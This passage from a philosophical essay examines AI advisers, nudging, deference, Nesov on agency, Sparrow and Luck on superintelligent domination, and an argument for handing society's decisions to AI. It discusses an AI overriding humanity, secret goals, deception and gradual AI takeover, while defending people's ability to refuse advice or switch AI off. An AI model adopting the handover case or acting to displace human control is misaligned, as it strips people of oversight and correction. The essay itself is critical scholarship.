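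Koralus explains the second danger through nudges, which change what people do without removing any of their options. An employer can nudge staff into a pension plan by enrolling everyone and letting them opt out. Some will stay enrolled only because they never read the form. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice comes in some frame. Koralus replies that a frame need not have a designer. Many old cities took shape gradually without a planner, so it would be misleading to call urban planning inevitable just because every city has a layout.

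Koralus fears that nudging by AI systems on a large scale would become a "soft totalitarianism". But his own evidence makes ordinary nudges seem less powerful. He notes that some framing effects weaken with experience, and that one analysis found no remaining evidence that nudging works after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. The experiment with sponsored books suggests that an AI adviser is more worrying, because it can answer objections and adapt to the person it is advising.

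His remedy is to build AI systems that, like Socrates, ask questions to help people examine their own views. This would suit the man deciding how much of his retirement savings to give away. But a question can steer someone as effectively as a recommendation. If the adviser asks him on his sister's birthday what she would have wanted, he is no more independent than if it had told him to give.

The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* objects to deferring to an AI, such as Anthropic's Claude, even when its advice is right. The essay first gives four arguments for deferring: people neglect large numbers, are confused about morality, fail to coordinate, and often fail to get what they want. It replies that a good life consists partly of making choices, including mistakes, and that a person who receives only correct answers never develops.

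This argument is persuasive about friendship or a career, where people learn what they care about partly by choosing badly, but less so about an insulin dose. The essay's better point is that a system may shape people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them. A user's contentment is then weak evidence that the advice suited her, because the system may have led her to want what it could provide.

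Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman draw a related worry from Aristotle. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, develops through practice, so a manager who lets an algorithm choose her staff will get worse at judging people. Nick Bostrom, by contrast, has suggested deferring to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would more likely be true. Under a compromise that philosophers call "epistemic heed", people would reason for themselves as much as possible while paying attention to what the superintelligence tells them.

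The difficulty comes when a person and her adviser disagree. Suppose she answers 60 of every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, her adviser answers 95 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 41 questions, and the adviser will be right on 38 of those. If she only wants the right answer and has no other evidence, she should follow the adviser whenever they disagree, so her own reasoning will never change what she does. Reasoning for herself may still be worthwhile, because it keeps her in practice and could help her notice if the adviser started to fail. Her reasoning matters more directly when the right answer depends on what she values.

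### Whether a superintelligence can make someone's decision

The adviser might be able to predict even what she values. Nesov, who writes online about AI and decision theory, argues in *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* that it still could not make her decision for her. Nesov thinks people make decisions even though physical laws govern everything they do, so a superintelligence that foresaw or simulated her choice would not take it away from her either.

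Nesov imagines that a superintelligence shows someone a formal proof of what she will do. She can ignore it and do something else, which would make the proof wrong. The proof becomes the reason for her action only if she is disposed to do whatever such proofs predict, which Nesov calls "no way to live".

The same reasoning creates a problem for a man who always does what his adviser predicts. He gives the money away or keeps it, depending on which the adviser tells him he will do. Either prediction would come true, so neither shows what he would have chosen without hearing it. An adviser could try to work that out and keep the answer to itself. But if he waits for the answer and acts on it, he is no longer making the choice that the adviser was supposed to predict. Nesov is right that a more intelligent adviser would still face this difficulty.

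Several readers objected that a superintelligence could control the circumstances in which people decide. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the stove controls whether the water boils without directing the individual molecules. Nesov replied that a person under such strong manipulation is no longer present to make decisions. Another reader doubted this, pointing out that a cult leader's follower still chooses to obey and can change her mind.

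The reader's argument is stronger than Nesov's. If extreme manipulation means by definition that the person no longer exists, Nesov's claim becomes true but does little to protect her. Miss Allcard was still the same person when she gave away her railway stock, but she lacked a fair opportunity to decide. A theory of what makes a choice one's own needs to explain how someone can lose that opportunity without ceasing to exist.

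Nesov's later essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, comes closer to such a theory. It considers all the life histories a person might have had and excludes those in which something rewrites her mind. Some of the remaining histories contain no superintelligence or "supercompetent swindlers", and in others she gradually becomes better at thinking. Her decisions across these histories, taken together, show what she would legitimately decide. Too much help from a superintelligence would spoil the result, because the decisions would no longer be mainly hers.

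Nesov's test resembles Christman's, but it considers many possible pasts instead of only the actual one. It avoids relying on what someone says after ten years with a persuasive adviser. But only a superintelligence could work out all those histories, so she would have to trust its account of them. The test could also reject good advice. If the man would support the charity only after a superintelligent adviser explained the charity's work, the gift might appear in very few of the histories, even though he understood the explanation and agreed with it. Nesov allows for histories in which people ask for such help, but then the result depends on how many of those to include.

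One reader of the later essay warned that people who defer to AI may never learn skills such as controlling their short-term urges. A person could then still be the author of her decisions in Nesov's sense but make them badly whenever the AI was unavailable.

### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

Sparrow (2023) would deny that people living with a superintelligence were free, even if every choice they made passed these tests. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people understand them.

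On this theory, a dog with a kind owner is not free, because it runs around only as long as the owner allows. A benevolent dictator's subjects are in the same position. Sparrow accepts that a government can use power without dominating its citizens, but only if they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that could outwit them. Even if the system never wanted to harm them, they would still depend on what it wanted. Pettit also says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could have such a relationship with a superintelligence.

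An adviser that can only talk would still have such power if it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Even if the man followed a sound argument for his gift, the adviser could have led him to a different conclusion if it had wanted to. His choice could then be his own by most of the philosophical tests while the adviser still dominated him. The preventive view of undue influence reflects a similar concern.

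Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, because a perfectly good God could interfere in human choices and nobody could resist or remove him. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, a conclusion many people would find hard to believe.

Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could override it for the right reasons. To support this, Luck imagines that humanity becomes decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In another, the AI stops it. Most of us would prefer the second future, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck also mentions Anca Gheaus's argument that parents must have some power to dominate their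 children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

This shows that domination is not always the worst outcome, but it does not remove Sparrow's practical concern. Luck's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to test whether an AI system is good, and a superintelligence might be able to deceive them. Luck admits to not being particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. Until someone can establish that it is, good advice cannot replace the ability to refuse that advice or switch the AI off.

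### Taking advice and handing over the decision

The man with $500,000 has so far approved each payment himself, so he can refuse a gift the adviser recommends. If he instead gave the adviser access to his account and told it to do whatever is best, he might learn about the gift only after it was made.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomy in particular actions from the autonomy of a person as a whole. The distinction is useful for delegation, because a person may freely decide to delegate and yet make none of the decisions that follow. Whether that matters depends on what he has handed over, since few people would feel less in charge of their lives because a system pays their electricity bill.

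Delegating can even leave someone with more control than taking advice. Suppose the man lets the system invest up to $20,000 a year in low-cost funds and give up to $5,000 a year to medical charities. It must report every January, and he can cancel at any time. He has chosen the purposes and limited how much a mistake can cost him. Another man only takes advice and keeps the final say over everything, but he approves each recommendation within seconds, including one to give away his house, so he has less control over what happens to him.

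The first man has made his own decision, and the system carries it out. For the decision to remain his, he needs to be able to find out what the system has done and to take the power back. Both abilities can weaken even if the rules don't change. If he stops reading the January reports, or always accepts the system's advice on whether to renew its authority, his right to cancel will no longer give him much control.

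### The case for handing society's decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that society should eventually hand over its decisions to AI systems that revise their values through moral reflection. The essay argues that such systems could become more virtuous than people, judge difficult questions better, and act quickly enough to manage a period of very rapid technological change. It compares fixing today's values permanently to letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs for every later society.

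The essay does not propose doing this now. Before the handover, people would need strong evidence that the systems were not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems would also have to be immensely intelligent, excellent at philosophy, and willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise stable in their preferences. They would need a good record on less important decisions, such as running a company.

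Much of the argument depends on how much people would lose by staying in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Continued human control would therefore probably lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. The essay presents these figures as guesses, and someone who thinks human institutions would do reasonably well has much less reason to give them up.

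Handing power to AI systems could be said to disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog answers that most future minds will probably be digital, and that humans who kept all the power might exclude vast numbers of them. Humans could hand over power by giving these minds ordinary political rights. They could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems made decisions about the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog adds that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. People already elect representatives and do not let children vote. Even if participation is valuable in itself, Bentham's Bulldog argues, the interests of so many other beings would outweigh that value.

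The comparison with elected representatives is weak, because voters can remove them. The handover would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system, through which people might otherwise reverse their decision. Political rights for digital minds raise a different problem. If each copy of an AI system had a vote, a company that could make a million copies might be able to manufacture a majority. Bentham's Bulldog recognises the danger of power grabs and suggests restricting systems that serve one organisation's interests, or requiring several different systems to agree, but someone would still have to enforce those rules.

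The proposal to divide up space is more attractive, because most people care far more about what happens nearby than about distant galaxies. But humans would keep the solar system only as long as the AI systems respected the agreement, which is the dependence that Sparrow objects to. A generation that voted for the handover after a fair debate would have made its own choice, but the handover would also bind its grandchildren, who never agreed to it and would live under decisions made by neither themselves nor anyone they could remove from power.

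AI systems could also take over without a vote. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could happen gradually, as they make more and more of the important decisions. A hospital, for example, might let an AI system decide which patients get intensive care beds. This involves deciding whose life to try to save first, even though it looks like a routine task. The hospital could keep that decision by setting the priorities itself, checking how the system applies them and making sure that its doctors could take over. The last may be the hardest, since doctors who have not allocated a bed for ten years may no longer know how to do it well.
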